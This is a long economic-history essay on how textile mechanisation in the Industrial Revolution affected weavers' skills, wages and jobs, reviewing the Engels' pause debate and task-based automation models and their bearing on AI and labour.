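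New weavers at the Lawrence Company spent their first few weeks on a day wage because they made so little cloth. Their output rose quickly and then more slowly for six months or longer. Weavers who started on three or four looms took longer to reach full speed than those who started on two. According to Bessen, the mill lost 2,783 yards of cloth output when it trained a new weaver on two looms and 10,502 yards when it trained one on three. Based on his figures for hours and output, these losses equalled about five weeks and about three months of an experienced weaver's production.

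The mill went from two looms per weaver to three in 1842, during a depression. Experienced weavers could not keep up, so the mill slowed the looms by about 15% and took roughly a year and a half to return them to the old speed. The average weaver minded 1.8 looms in 1835 and 3.4 in 1855. Each loom still made slightly less than four yards an hour, so a weaver's output rose from about 7 yards an hour to about 13. The company used the same model of loom throughout. Bessen attributes at most 0.3 percentage points of the 2.9% annual growth in output per weaver to inventions, and about 0.1 to the substitution of machines for labour as wages rose. He credits most of the rest to what the weavers had learned.

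Older histories of Lowell describe the same episode as a "stretch-out" in which the owners made women work harder. Bessen responds that the timing does not fit. The piece rate stayed the same for several months after the change, so weavers had the strongest reason to exert themselves in June and July of 1842, but their output rose only in early 1844. He also doubts that they were holding back on purpose, because output did not fall when the mill cut the piece rate in August and again in the winter. This evidence is persuasive that effort alone could not have produced the increase, but the women may also have worked harder as well as more skilfully, as Bessen allows. His figure for learning is also partly the growth left over after he subtracted everything he could measure.

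Weavers received very little of the gain. By early 1843 the piece rate was 28% lower than before the change. A woman running three looms at full speed made 50% more cloth but earned only about 8% more (1.5 × 0.72 = 1.08). While the looms ran 15% slower, she earned about 8% less than before the change. Weavers in 1855 earned 9.6% more an hour than weavers in 1835, for about 80% more cloth.

Bessen's model also explains why the owners had not made the change earlier. The most profitable number of looms per weaver rises with

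(wage × length of time the weaver stays) ÷ price paid for weaving

High wages made it worth getting more output from each worker. When workers stayed longer, the mill had time to recover the cost of training them, and when cloth was cheap, the output lost during training was worth less. By 1842 cloth had become cheaper relative to wages, and weavers were staying longer. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, adds that the earlier weavers had mostly been literate farm girls who worked in Lowell temporarily. After 1842 the mills increasingly hired local people, including illiterate and Irish workers. These recruits learned more slowly but stayed. Schooling was therefore a poor guide to who would become the most productive weaver, and it mattered less over time.

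Bessen (2015) writes that factory wages stagnated for decades, then rose sharply once technical skills and training became standardised. While every mill had its own machines and methods, a weaver's skill was worth little to other employers, so they had no reason to bid for her. Once mills used similar looms in similar ways, she could take her skill elsewhere, and late in the nineteenth century weavers' wages rose sharply compared with those of other workers. *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* (Bessen, 2011) describes a general pattern in which machines removed some of the weaver's tasks and made her skill at the remaining ones more valuable.

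The American timeline does not apply exactly to Lancashire. English weavers were cheaper to employ and minded fewer looms than Americans did after 1842, so they probably had less to learn at the start. But the basic division of labour between weaver and machine was the same. It also appeared in Japan, where Okazaki describes power looms taking over silk weavers' routine work in the early twentieth century and leaving them to deal with stoppages.

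### Whether skill was destroyed, moved or made anew

For industry in general, the most detailed evidence comes from an inquiry that the US Congress ordered in the 1890s. Agents of the Commissioner of Labor chose several hundred precisely described products and visited factories that made them with up-to-date machinery. They recorded each operation, who did it and how long it took. They then looked for somebody who made the same thing by hand. About a quarter of the hand producers were still working, in rural areas. For the rest, the agents had to find employers or workmen who remembered the old methods. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024) matched 4,398 operations across 550 products and used job titles to class each worker as skilled or not.

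In the average operation, skilled manual workers did 43% of the work in the hand workshop and 12% in the factory. Semi-skilled machine hands mostly replaced them, and their share rose from 51% to 83%. In 36% of operations the factory used less-skilled workers than the hand workshop, and in nearly all of those it replaced skilled workers completely.

Machines caused less of this deskilling than one would expect. Only 55% of the factory operations used steam or water power, and the share of skilled work also fell in the others, from 42% to about 18%. To separate the effect of power from other changes, Atack and colleagues used the wording of each task, such as "cutting". The type of action did not depend on the decisions of a particular factory owner, but it affected how easy an operation was to mechanise, because by the 1890s engineers knew how to apply power to some actions and not to others.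 On this estimate, power explains 16% of the deskilling, or about six of the 36 operations deskilled in every hundred. Dividing the work into smaller steps explains much more. That result favours Charles Babbage, who had thought an employer could save on skill without any machine, over Ure, who credited the machine.

The same thing happened outside textiles, in bootmaking. Schneider and Vipond note that sewing and riveting machines took over the bootmaker's hand sewing. In the American inquiry, one shoemaker made a hundred pairs of men's lace shoes by hand, while the factory split the job into separate operations, one of which was just cutting out the linings. The shoemaker's craft was knowing how to do all of these operations, which no single factory worker needed to know.

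These figures probably overstate the loss. The agents picked the most advanced factories they could find, and the comparison covers only operations that existed under both methods, so it leaves out those that were new to the factory. It also leaves out the people who maintained the machines or kept the accounts. A deeper problem is that the figures judge skill by job title. The most common title in the inquiry was "machine hand", which Atack and colleagues classed as semi-skilled, along with other jobs that needed only short training. A Lowell weaver with a year's practice on three looms would probably fall into the same class as someone who had learned a simple task in a week.

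The longest English series is also based on job titles. Alexandra de Pleijt and Jacob Weisdorf took occupations from English parish registers between 1550 and 1850 and assigned each a skill level. Marginal Revolution's *The loss of skill in the Industrial Revolution* (2014) reports their result as substantial deskilling, mostly among manual workers. In 1550 only about a quarter of manual workers were unskilled, and the proportion grew over the next three centuries. But the series starts more than two hundred years before the jenny, so machinery can't be the only cause. Parish clerks rarely recorded women's occupations, so the series covers mainly men and misses the hand spinners, the largest group of workers that the machines displaced. It also classes weavers as low-skilled, so the collapse of plain handloom weaving would hardly register as a loss of skill.

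Other studies, by contrast, link mechanisation to a more skilled workforce. In 2020 de Pleijt, Weisdorf and Alessandro Nuvolari compared English counties by the number of steam engines installed there by 1800. Counties with more engines had a larger share of skilled workers. Since skilled workers might themselves have attracted engines, the study used the presence of coal-bearing rock, which made steam cheap, to predict where the engines would go, and the result held. The same counties did worse on literacy and schooling, so mechanisation raised the demand for skills learned at work but not for those taught in school. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda found in 2023 that industry grew fastest in counties that had started with low wages and plenty of mechanical skill, and that literacy made little difference. Mechanisation therefore depended on craftsmen who could work metal accurately,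 as well as increasing the demand for them.

Brugger and Gehrke (2018), in *Skilling and deskilling*, reviewed this literature and concluded that industrialisation polarised the workforce, lowering the skill that most jobs needed while raising the demand for a smaller number of highly skilled people. They think Marx was broadly right about why employers wanted machines that needed less skill, but wrong to assume that employers would never knowingly adopt a machine that needed more.

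Polarisation describes the mill well, except for the weavers, whose new skill went unrecognised for decades. Some skills lost their value. The croppers' skill with hand shears became useless, and the wool combers, whose work had been the best paid at Sudbury, lost their trade to combing machines in the 1840s and 1850s. Other skills passed to the mechanics who built and repaired the machines. Running several power looms and mule spinning were new skills, and very often different people held them, usually younger and, in weaving, more often women.

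John Ramsay McCulloch, an economist who followed Ricardo, wrote in 1821 that workers skilled in one branch of industry seldom had much difficulty becoming as skilled in another. Few handloom weavers could make such a move at the time. To get one of the good jobs in the mill, a weaver of forty would have needed to start as a mechanic's apprentice or a spinner's piecer at about the age his own children were now going to work.

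## The dispute over workers' pay during industrialisation, 1845 to 2026

The hand spinners and handloom weavers lost badly, but most British workers did neither job. Since Friedrich Engels published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845, people have argued about whether workers as a whole gained. Engels, whose father was a German manufacturer with a share in a Manchester cotton mill, had spent almost two years in the city. He wrote that industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners".

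The leading economists of the time also expected wages to stay low. Malthus and Ricardo thought that any rise in pay would make the population grow until competition for work pushed pay back down. Marx thought that labour-saving machines would keep the demand for workers too weak for pay to rise. Among historians, the pessimists see little gain in pay before about 1840, while the optimists see an earlier and larger gain.

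### Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, quantified the pessimists' case and named the period. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage of manual workers by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. During the pause, the gains that did not reach workers went to the owners of capital. Labour's share of national income fell from around 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the profit share rose from 20% to over 40%. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

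Allen built a small model of the economy to explain why the pause began and ended. In the model, an invention that lets one person do the work of two has the same effect as adding a worker, who needs capital such as equipment. Much of this capital was housing and other buildings, because industry drew people into towns. Extra labour could not easily replace capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.2 in 1810, which means that if capital became 10% more expensive relative to labour, employers would use only about 2% less of it per worker. When invention sped up after 1800, capital became scarce, its owners earned more from it, and wages stood still.

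The higher profits then paid for the missing capital. Family budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so in the model capitalists and landlords do all the saving:

investment ÷ national income = 0.196 × profits' share + 0.138 × land rents' share

With Allen's shares for 1800 (25.9% for profits and 18.3% for rents), this gives an investment rate of 7.6%, and with his shares for 1840 (38.5% and 12.5%), it rises to 9.3%. By the middle of the century Britain had enough capital to match its new methods, and wages began to rise with productivity. Allen concludes that wages could not have kept up with productivity earlier, because owners would have had too little profit to invest. That follows only if better-paid workers would still have saved nothing, and the budgets of poor families can't show what they would have done with more money.

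Allen's model produces a turning point in wages at about the right date. This counts in its favour, because he did not build the turning point into it. He did build in a fall in labour's share, from 68% in 1770 to 58% in 1860, so the model can explain such a fall but is not evidence that one happened.

### Choosing a price index

To turn money wages into real wages, historians need a price index, which tracks the cost of what a typical family bought and gives more weight to the items it spent more on. Records from the period are patchy, so historians disagree about both the prices and the weights.

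The 12% in Allen's comparison comes from Charles Feinstein, an Oxford economic historian who had collected new figures for pay and prices. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), he also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He estimated that a typical working-class family was less than 15% better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

Gregory Clark, the best-known recent optimist, followed the wages of building workers over eight centuries in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005). His later series shows real earnings rising by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen examined Clark's and Feinstein's price indexes and built a third from the parts he judged better, which came out much closer to Feinstein's. Combined with Feinstein's money wages, Allen's index gives a gain of 18% over the same sixty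 years. Allen used this series in his model, although the comparison he opens with uses Feinstein's figure of 12%.

Nicholas Crafts, who had helped produce the output estimates that Allen relied on, re-examined these figures in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020; journal version 2022). Using Allen's method, he found that output per worker had risen by 39%, not 46%. He also cites a 2019 estimate by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, who used yearly incomes instead of day wages.

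| Measure | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's money wages with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |

Only the 12% and 18% estimates use the same money wages, so the six-point gap between them comes from the choice of price index. The larger estimates also use different pay records. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them and keeps Allen's series. Allen reports that even Clark's wages show a pause, though a milder one, when he puts them into his model.

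The historian Hans-Joachim Voth has argued that the working year grew longer in this period. Allen did not adjust for this, and says that extra work may account for some of the rise in output per worker. If people did work more, part of any gain in yearly earnings was payment for longer hours.

### One money wage, two trends

A historian can also divide the wage by the price of what workers make. The result, called the product wage, measures what labour costs the employer, and it can move differently from the real wage. In this invented example, a mill worker's money wage never changes.

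| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly wage | 120d | 120d |
| Price of a yard of cloth | 12d | 8d |
| Price of a basket of the goods the worker buys | 12d | 11d |
| Cloth made in a week | 20 yards | 30 yards |
| Wage measured in baskets (real wage) | 10 | 10.9 |
| Wage measured in cloth (product wage) | 10 yards | 15 yards |
| Value of the cloth made | 240d | 240d |
| Labour's share | 50% | 50% |

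Output per worker and the product wage have both risen by 50%, but the real wage has risen by only 9%. The worker is hardly better off, and the employer's share of the income has not grown. The gain from better machinery has gone to the people who buy the cloth.

Many buyers of British cloth lived abroad. Crafts cites an index of the price of British exports relative to imports, which fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840. Britain therefore got 44% fewer imports for the same quantity of exports, and foreign customers received part of the benefit of the new machines.

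Crafts applied this reasoning to the whole economy. He kept the money wages that Allen had used, but divided them by the price of everything Britain produced, which Stephen Broadberry and colleagues had estimated year by year in 2015. Between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 43.9%, the real wage by 27.1% and the product wage by 39.8%. He then worked out labour's share for each decade, starting from 55.8% in 1800:

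labour's share = 55.8% × (product wage relative to 1800 ÷ output per worker relative to 1800)

For 1840, this gives a labour share of 55.8% × (1.342 ÷ 1.265), or 59.2%. The share was 61.0% in 1770 and 60.2% in 1860, so it hardly changed overall. The share going to profits rose from 17.2% to 31.3%, while the share going to land rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. Crafts describes this as income passing from the old rich to the new rich. He thinks that if the phrase "Engels' pause" fits labour's share at all, it fits the late eighteenth century, when the share fell by about five points.

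Allen put labour's share at 49.0% in 1840, ten points below Crafts's figure. Most of that gap comes from prices. The formula gives 51.3% if it uses Crafts's output figures but replaces the price of output with the cost of living. Prices matter less in 1820, when the same substitution gives 55.9%, compared with 59.0% for Crafts and 48.3% for Allen. The rest of the gap is mainly due to output, because Allen had output per worker growing by 0.63% a year between 1800 and 1830, while the newer estimates put it at 0.31%.

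Allen had partly foreseen the objection about prices. He also calculated labour's share with wages and national income both in the money of the day, which requires no price index, and found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But that calculation depends on an older estimate of national income, and his own later work found no fall. In 2019 he used social tables, in which contemporaries had listed the number of families in each class and what they earned, and found that labour's share was 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts has the better case on labour's share.

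His figures still show a pause in living standards. The average real wage was 11.6% higher in 1820 than in 1770, and 14.3% higher by 1830. Pay then rose much faster, by 17% in the 1840s alone.

### Population, food prices and war

Britain's population grew by about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13% a year over the next fifty years. Crafts uses this to argue that the slow rise in pay was an achievement. Studies of the earlier economy suggest that it could support population growth of slightly under 0.5% a year without a fall in real wages, and that each extra 1% of people lowered wages by about 0.7%. By 1820 Britain had about 35% more people than growth at that rate would have produced. In the earlier economy this would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but they rose. Crafts (2021) repeats in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* that slow wage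 growth may count as a good outcome. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson also blame rapid population growth for the pause.

Allen's model partly supports this view. When he ran it with the historical inventions but no population growth, wages rose almost in step with output and the pause disappeared. He argues that a growing population needed so much new housing and equipment that capital stayed scarce. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when real wages were rising quickly, so he concludes that population growth caused a pause only while capital was short.

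War and food prices are an older explanation. Bad harvests and the wars with France raised the price of food, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it high until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Allen leaves out these factors because his model fits without them. That is a weak reason, since he estimated the model from the same years, and its estimates of other factors could already include the effect of expensive food. Crafts's two wage series also suggest that prices mattered, since they imply that between 1780 and 1840 the cost of living rose by about 19% relative to the price of what Britain produced.

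It is harder to say how much of that the Corn Laws caused. Their repeal cannot be the only reason pay jumped in the 1840s. Cheaper food should have lowered workers' living costs more than the price of British output, which included many manufactured goods, and so raised the real wage more than the product wage. But the product wage rose by 18% in that decade, slightly more than the real wage.

### The pause enters the argument about AI

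Economists took up Allen's figures when they began to worry about automation. Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) used his 46% growth in output per worker and 12% growth in pay to warn that workers might again wait decades to benefit from a new technology. By those figures, output per worker grew 3.8 times as much as pay. Crafts got 1.6 times for 1770 to 1840, but part of the difference comes from starting ten years earlier. His table gives about 1.8 times from 1780.

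Crafts also objects to using the period as a template for AI. People fear that AI will raise output quickly while labour's share of income collapses, and in his figures neither happened during the Industrial Revolution. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to that growth between 1800 and 1830, because early engines burned too much coal to be worth using widely. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers. If AI does spread quickly through most kinds of work, the British record gives no reason to expect labour's share to hold up, because Britain saw no comparable change.

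Press and policy writers have mostly argued about whether the pause happened. In August 2025 the commentator James Pethokoukis warned in the *Washington Post* that a long wait for the benefits of AI could lead politicians to hold the technology back. That December, the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) gave the familiar account in which real wages stagnated until the middle of the nineteenth century while output per worker rose. The same month, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, replied to Pethokoukis in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*.

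ITIF is right that labour's share changed little and that productivity grew slowly. Its claim that wages did not take fifty years to rise is much weaker, because the article it cites reports large gains after 1820, fifty years after Crafts's series begins. Its statement that there was too little new output for workers or owners to capture is also hard to reconcile with Crafts's figures, in which profits' share grew from 17.2% to 25.2% between 1770 and 1820.

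ITIF also says that debt from the wars with France held down incomes. But taxpayers paid the interest on that debt to lenders, who were generally richer, so it would help to explain why workers in particular did badly. ITIF attributes the phrase "Engels' pause" to Engels and distrusts it for that reason, but Allen coined it in 2009.

ITIF's argument does not answer Acemoglu and Johnson's case, which does not depend on the national average. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) presents the weavers as a case in which new technology did not benefit everyone. Wage figures reproduced by Acemoglu and Johnson show that average pay across the cotton industry fell by nearly half between 1806 and 1820. According to Knowable Magazine, Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to help more people share the benefits of AI, through retraining and other measures. The wage figures support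 the claim that workers at the centre of a technological change can lose heavily for a long time, but they don't show that most British workers did.

Chinese writers have also applied the phrase "Engels' pause" to AI. *AI时代别让“恩格斯停顿”重演* (2026), a report on the financial news site 东方财富网, describes an October 2026 seminar on how to avoid such a pause. In *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* (2026), a September column for the business outlet Caixin (财新网), the economic writers Li Jia and Zhang Dandan ask whether the pause will recur. They see a similarity in the role of capital, because the owners of scarce computing power, electricity and infrastructure are the first to collect high returns. Modern capital markets can raise money faster than the capitalists in Allen's account could, so the shortage may not last for decades.

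In Allen's model, production needs both machines and workers, so wages had to rise once capital became plentiful. Li and Zhang's more important point is that AI can do a worker's task outright as well as help with it, so more capital need not mean more demand for workers. They conclude that the end of any pause would depend largely on how people use the technology. This is a better reason for caution about the historical parallel than anything in ITIF's reply, and it means nobody can count on the Victorian recovery in wages happening again.

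### What an average hides

Crafts acknowledges that machines had a devastating effect on some workers, and gives the handloom weavers as the most notorious example. Average pay can still rise despite losses like theirs. Britain had about 4.7 million people in work in 1801, by Allen's figures, and 184,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1806, or about 4% of that number. The weavers' pay fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820. If they had started on the national average, their losses alone would have lowered that average by about 2%, which a small rise for everyone else would have offset.

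Many hand spinners stopped earning altogether, which presents a different problem. Suppose that eight workers earn 100d a week and two earn 25d, an average of 85d. If the two low-paid workers lose their jobs and drop out of the calculation, the average rises to 100d, although nobody's pay has risen and the ten together earn 50d less. A wage series that covers only people in work can therefore rise when a badly paid trade disappears. Feinstein's allowance for unemployment probably missed most of the spinners, since nobody had counted them.

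Averages also don't show who filled the new jobs. Crafts cites Allen's finding that the number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of shopkeepers and clerks, grew from 253,000 (8.6% of families) in 1798 to 649,000 (15.4%) in 1846. Those jobs help to explain why labour's share held up. A weaver's grandson might have become a clerk, but the totals don't show how often that happened or how many weavers lived to see it.

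A national average can show how much growth there was to share. Output per worker rose by less than 2% in total between 1800 and 1820, when the weavers lost most of their pay. Faster growth elsewhere in the economy could have given them better jobs to move to, but there was very little.

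## From textile history to models of automation, 2013–2024

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, researchers at Oxford, estimated that 47% of American jobs were vulnerable to computerisation. According to *The Technology Trap*, a review of Frey's later book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a well-known economist told him that the new wave of automation was "just like" the Industrial Revolution in England and so gave no cause for alarm. Frey, who knew how people had lived in England between 1780 and 1840, thought that if the comparison was right, "alarm bells should be ringing".

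Both had the same history in mind. To make a forecast from the history of the mills, an economist needs a general account of how machines change the demand for workers, and in 2013 the leading accounts came from the twentieth century.

### Why the older accounts fit 1800 badly

One account held that new technology favours skill by raising demand for highly educated workers, whose pay advantage grows unless schools and universities produce more of them quickly enough. Schneider and Vipond point out that in this model new technology does not lower the real pay of less educated workers, and that the model leaves out job losses. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, the economists most closely associated with this account, found that new technology went with higher pay in the United States between 1909 and 1929, but thought that the inventions of the first Industrial Revolution might have reduced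 the need for skill. A child could mind a water frame, and the English counties with the most steam engines did worse on schooling.

A second account, from 2003, focused on tasks instead of workers. A computer can follow any rule that a programmer can write down, so it takes over routine work such as bookkeeping, much of it in the middle of the pay scale. The account explains some older changes well. When steamships replaced sailing ships, owners hired unskilled men in place of able seamen but also needed engineers, and average pay was 40% higher on steamships.

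The idea that machines replace routine, middle-wage work explains the spinning machines badly. Hand spinning was at the bottom of the pay scale. Drawing out the fibre was also not routine in the programmer's sense, because the spinner did it by touch and could hardly have written down how. Arkwright did not need her instructions, because his rollers stretched the cotton in a different way.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

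*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) also focuses on tasks but does not assume that only routine ones are at risk. In its model, making anything involves a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for the same output (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so people buy more of this product or of others, and employers need more workers for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, such as repairing power looms.

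Automation lowers labour's share of income in this model, and new tasks raise it. Whether automation also lowers wages depends on the difference between workers' average product and their marginal product. The average product is total output divided by the number of workers, and the marginal product is what one more worker would add. Employers compare the wage with the marginal product when deciding whether to hire, so where they compete for workers, pay follows the marginal product. If a mill were so automatic that one watchman could run it, his average product would be all the cloth the mill makes, but a second watchman would add nothing.

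Acemoglu and Johnson note that economists generally presume the two measures move together. They do if labour's share of income stays fixed, but automation changes that share. With competition for workers,

wage = labour's share × output ÷ number of workers

Suppose 100 people make goods worth £1,000 a week through five tasks that each account for a fifth of the cost. People do four of the tasks and a machine does the fifth, so labour's share is 0.8 and each worker earns £8. Then a machine takes over one more task, and labour's share falls to 0.6. In the table, all 100 people stay in work and their output is valued at unchanged prices.

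| | Tasks done by people | Labour's share | Weekly output | Output per worker | Weekly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | £1,000 | £10.00 | £8.00 |
| Output grows by a fifth | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | £1,200 | £12.00 | £7.20 |
| Output grows by a third | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | £1,333 | £13.33 | £8.00 |
| Output grows by half | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | £1,500 | £15.00 | £9.00 |
| Output grows by a fifth and people gain a new task | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | £1,200 | £12.00 | £8.00 |

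Because 0.8 ÷ 0.6 is 1.33, wages rise only if output grows by more than a third. If output grows by a fifth, the average worker produces 20% more and earns 10% less. If custom kept the wage at £8, employers could pay at most 90 of the 100 people. In the last row, adding a sixth task that people do, with the same weight as the others, brings the wage back to £8 with no further growth in output, which is why new tasks matter so much in this model.

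Acemoglu and Johnson use this reasoning to explain why pay lagged for so long in Britain. Cheap yarn had a large productivity effect because weavers were still needed to turn it into cloth. Cheap weaving had a much smaller effect, since spinning was already mechanised and clothes were a small part of most families' spending. In their account, new tasks mattered little until the railways of the 1830s and did not become common until after 1850.

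The model fits the historical record imperfectly. Displacement explains the handloom weavers' losses well only after 1820, when power looms spread. The hand spinners are a much clearer case. In Crafts's figures, labour's share of national income also hardly changed between 1770 and 1860. The model allows for that if automation affected only a small part of the economy, but then automation is a weak explanation for slow national wage growth.

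Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to recent American data, inferring changes in tasks from industry figures because they could not observe tasks directly. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, a weaker flow of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. New work has still been important over a longer period. Schneider and Vipond cite an MIT report which found that more than 60% of American employment in 2018 was in kinds of work not yet "invented" in 1940. The model assumes that people will do the new tasks, but economists drop this assumption when they model AI that can do nearly all work.

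### When cheaper cloth creates jobs

The productivity effect depends on how much more people buy when a product becomes cheaper. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, built a separate argument on this point. If a worker makes A yards of cloth an hour at a wage of w, competition should bring the price of a yard down to w ÷ A. The number of hours worked, L, is the amount of cloth people want at that price, D(p), divided by A:

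L = D(p) ÷ A, where p = w ÷ A

The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that an industry employs 1,000 people, and a new machine halves both the price of a yard of cloth and the labour needed to make it. If the elasticity is 2, sales quadruple and the industry needs 2,000 workers. If it is 1, sales double and employment stays at 1,000. If it is 0.5, sales rise by only 41%, and about 290 people lose their jobs.

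Bessen's explanation of why the elasticity of demand changes over time goes back to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote in the 1840s. People value different uses of a product differently. They will pay a lot for their first set of clothes, but they will buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. While cloth is too expensive for many uses, a price cut leads people to buy much more. Once it is cheap, most of those uses are already covered, so further cuts increase demand less.

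In an invented example of the effect on jobs, a town has 1,200 possible uses for a yard of cloth, and their value to buyers ranges evenly from nothing to 12d. Labour costs 1d an hour and is the only cost.

| Price of a yard | Hours of labour in a yard | Yards sold | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10d | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 5d | 5 | 700 | 3,500 |
| 2½d | 2½ | 950 | 2,375 |
| 1¼d | 1¼ | 1,075 | 1,344 |

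The machinery improves at the same pace throughout, yet employment first rises by three-quarters and then falls below where it started.

American textile employment rose and then fell. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. American mills weaving broad cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Foreign competition accounts for part of the later loss, especially after 1995. Steel and cars later went through the same cycle, with elasticity falling from 3.49 to 0.16 for steel and from 6.77 to 0.15 for cars.

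Bessen's curves match consumption very closely over these long periods, but this is weaker support for his model than it seems, because a smooth curve will often fit a quantity that grows steadily for a century. He also notes that the model holds only if cloth has no close substitutes or the prices of its substitutes hardly change. Cotton competed with wool and linen, so some of the new cotton jobs may have replaced jobs in those trades.

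The model needs adjusting when a machine changes only one stage of production. Allen's standard piece of British cotton cloth cost 279d. If the weaver received 60d of that, a loom that halved the weaving labour would have saved 30d and lowered the price by about 11%. Sales would then have had to double to keep as many people weaving, which requires an elasticity of demand of about 6, nearly three times Bessen's American figure for 1810. Cheaper yarn helped weavers because it lowered the price of cloth without reducing the weaving in each yard. On this reckoning, demand could easily produce a boom for weavers when spinning was mechanised, but could not grow enough to preserve their jobs when weaving itself was mechanised.

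Bessen's argument is strong on the number of jobs in an industry, but his model takes wages as given. The British cotton industry more than doubled its workforce between 1788 and 1820, yet its average pay fell by almost half between 1806 and 1820.

The argument also applies only to machines that leave people part of the work. If a machine does all of it, cheaper cloth creates no jobs. Bessen thinks this is rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. A similar list for Britain in 1770 would have included several occupations that automation later largely eliminated, including hand spinner and cropper.

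Bessen applied the argument to AI only for the next ten or twenty years. After that, he wrote, demand might be satisfied in many markets, and AI might completely replace many more occupations. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) concludes that some industries will shrink while others grow, and that workers may face disruptive moves between them.

### Whether displaced workers found other jobs

The most reassuring account of those moves is *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* by Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015). They accept that mechanisation caused great distress but argue that it did not cause mass unemployment. Early machines could do only a limited range of tasks, so factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products then created industries that no economist of the time had foreseen, and a handloom weaver's children could become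 engineers or telegraph operators. The transition was mostly over in one generation, and after 1840 people could also emigrate to North America.

They also point out that people who attacked the factories complained of long hours and bad conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of work. They add that forecasts of mass unemployment have often failed. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader who expected that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's workers could make everything people needed. Nothing like that has happened in the thirty years since.

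Machines can also shorten working hours without putting anyone out of a job. In the most industrialised Western countries, yearly hours per employee fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998. Mokyr and his co-authors would not worry much about a further fall if everybody shared in it, but recent gains in free time have been uneven. Between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week, while college graduates gained less than one hour.

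This account is weakest on hand spinners. Mokyr and colleagues name handloom weavers and framework knitters as the home workers whom factories wiped out. Benjamin Schneider's later estimate that some 700,000 people lost hand-spinning work is difficult to reconcile with the claim that large-scale technological unemployment did not happen. Long hours in a Manchester mill also don't show whether a woman in Suffolk had any work.

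Schneider and Vipond show that mechanising the British boot trade destroyed about 150,000 jobs and created about 142,000. The net loss was only about 8,000, but the old bootmakers did not move into the new jobs. In the United States, automatic telephone exchanges pushed operators into worse-paid work or out of employment. Mokyr and colleagues are right that the British economy eventually created more jobs than it lost, but they concede that displaced workers suffered real harm and that, by many estimates, pay took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity.

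### Bargaining power and the choice of machines

Acemoglu and Johnson think that workers gain from new technology when it makes an additional worker more valuable and when workers are strong enough to claim part of the benefit, so wages do not catch up by themselves. The second condition matters because wages partly depend on bargaining. If a worker brings in 12s a week for a mill and could earn only 6s elsewhere, any wage between the two is possible, and a better machine need not raise the wage.

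Cotton workers had little bargaining power. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and joining together to raise wages was illegal until 1824. Acemoglu and Johnson add that local factory owners agreed not to hire workers who had left one another's mills. Some inventions also weaken workers directly, especially those that make workers easier to monitor. In their account, both technology and the balance of power shifted in workers' favour after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry created new tasks, and American methods that used standard parts gave less-skilled workers new technical jobs. More men got the vote, and unions won the right to negotiate.

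Acemoglu and Johnson's boldest claim is that much of this was a choice. Inventors respond to prices, profits and whoever has influence, so different incentives would have produced different machines and better-run factories. They want AI developers to concentrate on tools that give workers better information for solving problems. An article for the IMF suggests starting with education and health, because personalised lessons or treatments could need more staff.

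The history of the self-acting mule supports their claim about how employers organised work. Men minded it in Lancashire and women in the west of Scotland, so the machine did not determine who would run it. Their claim about invention itself is harder to support. Nobody has described a loom that Lancashire could have built in 1810 that would have made cloth as cheaply as the power loom and kept the hand weavers employed.

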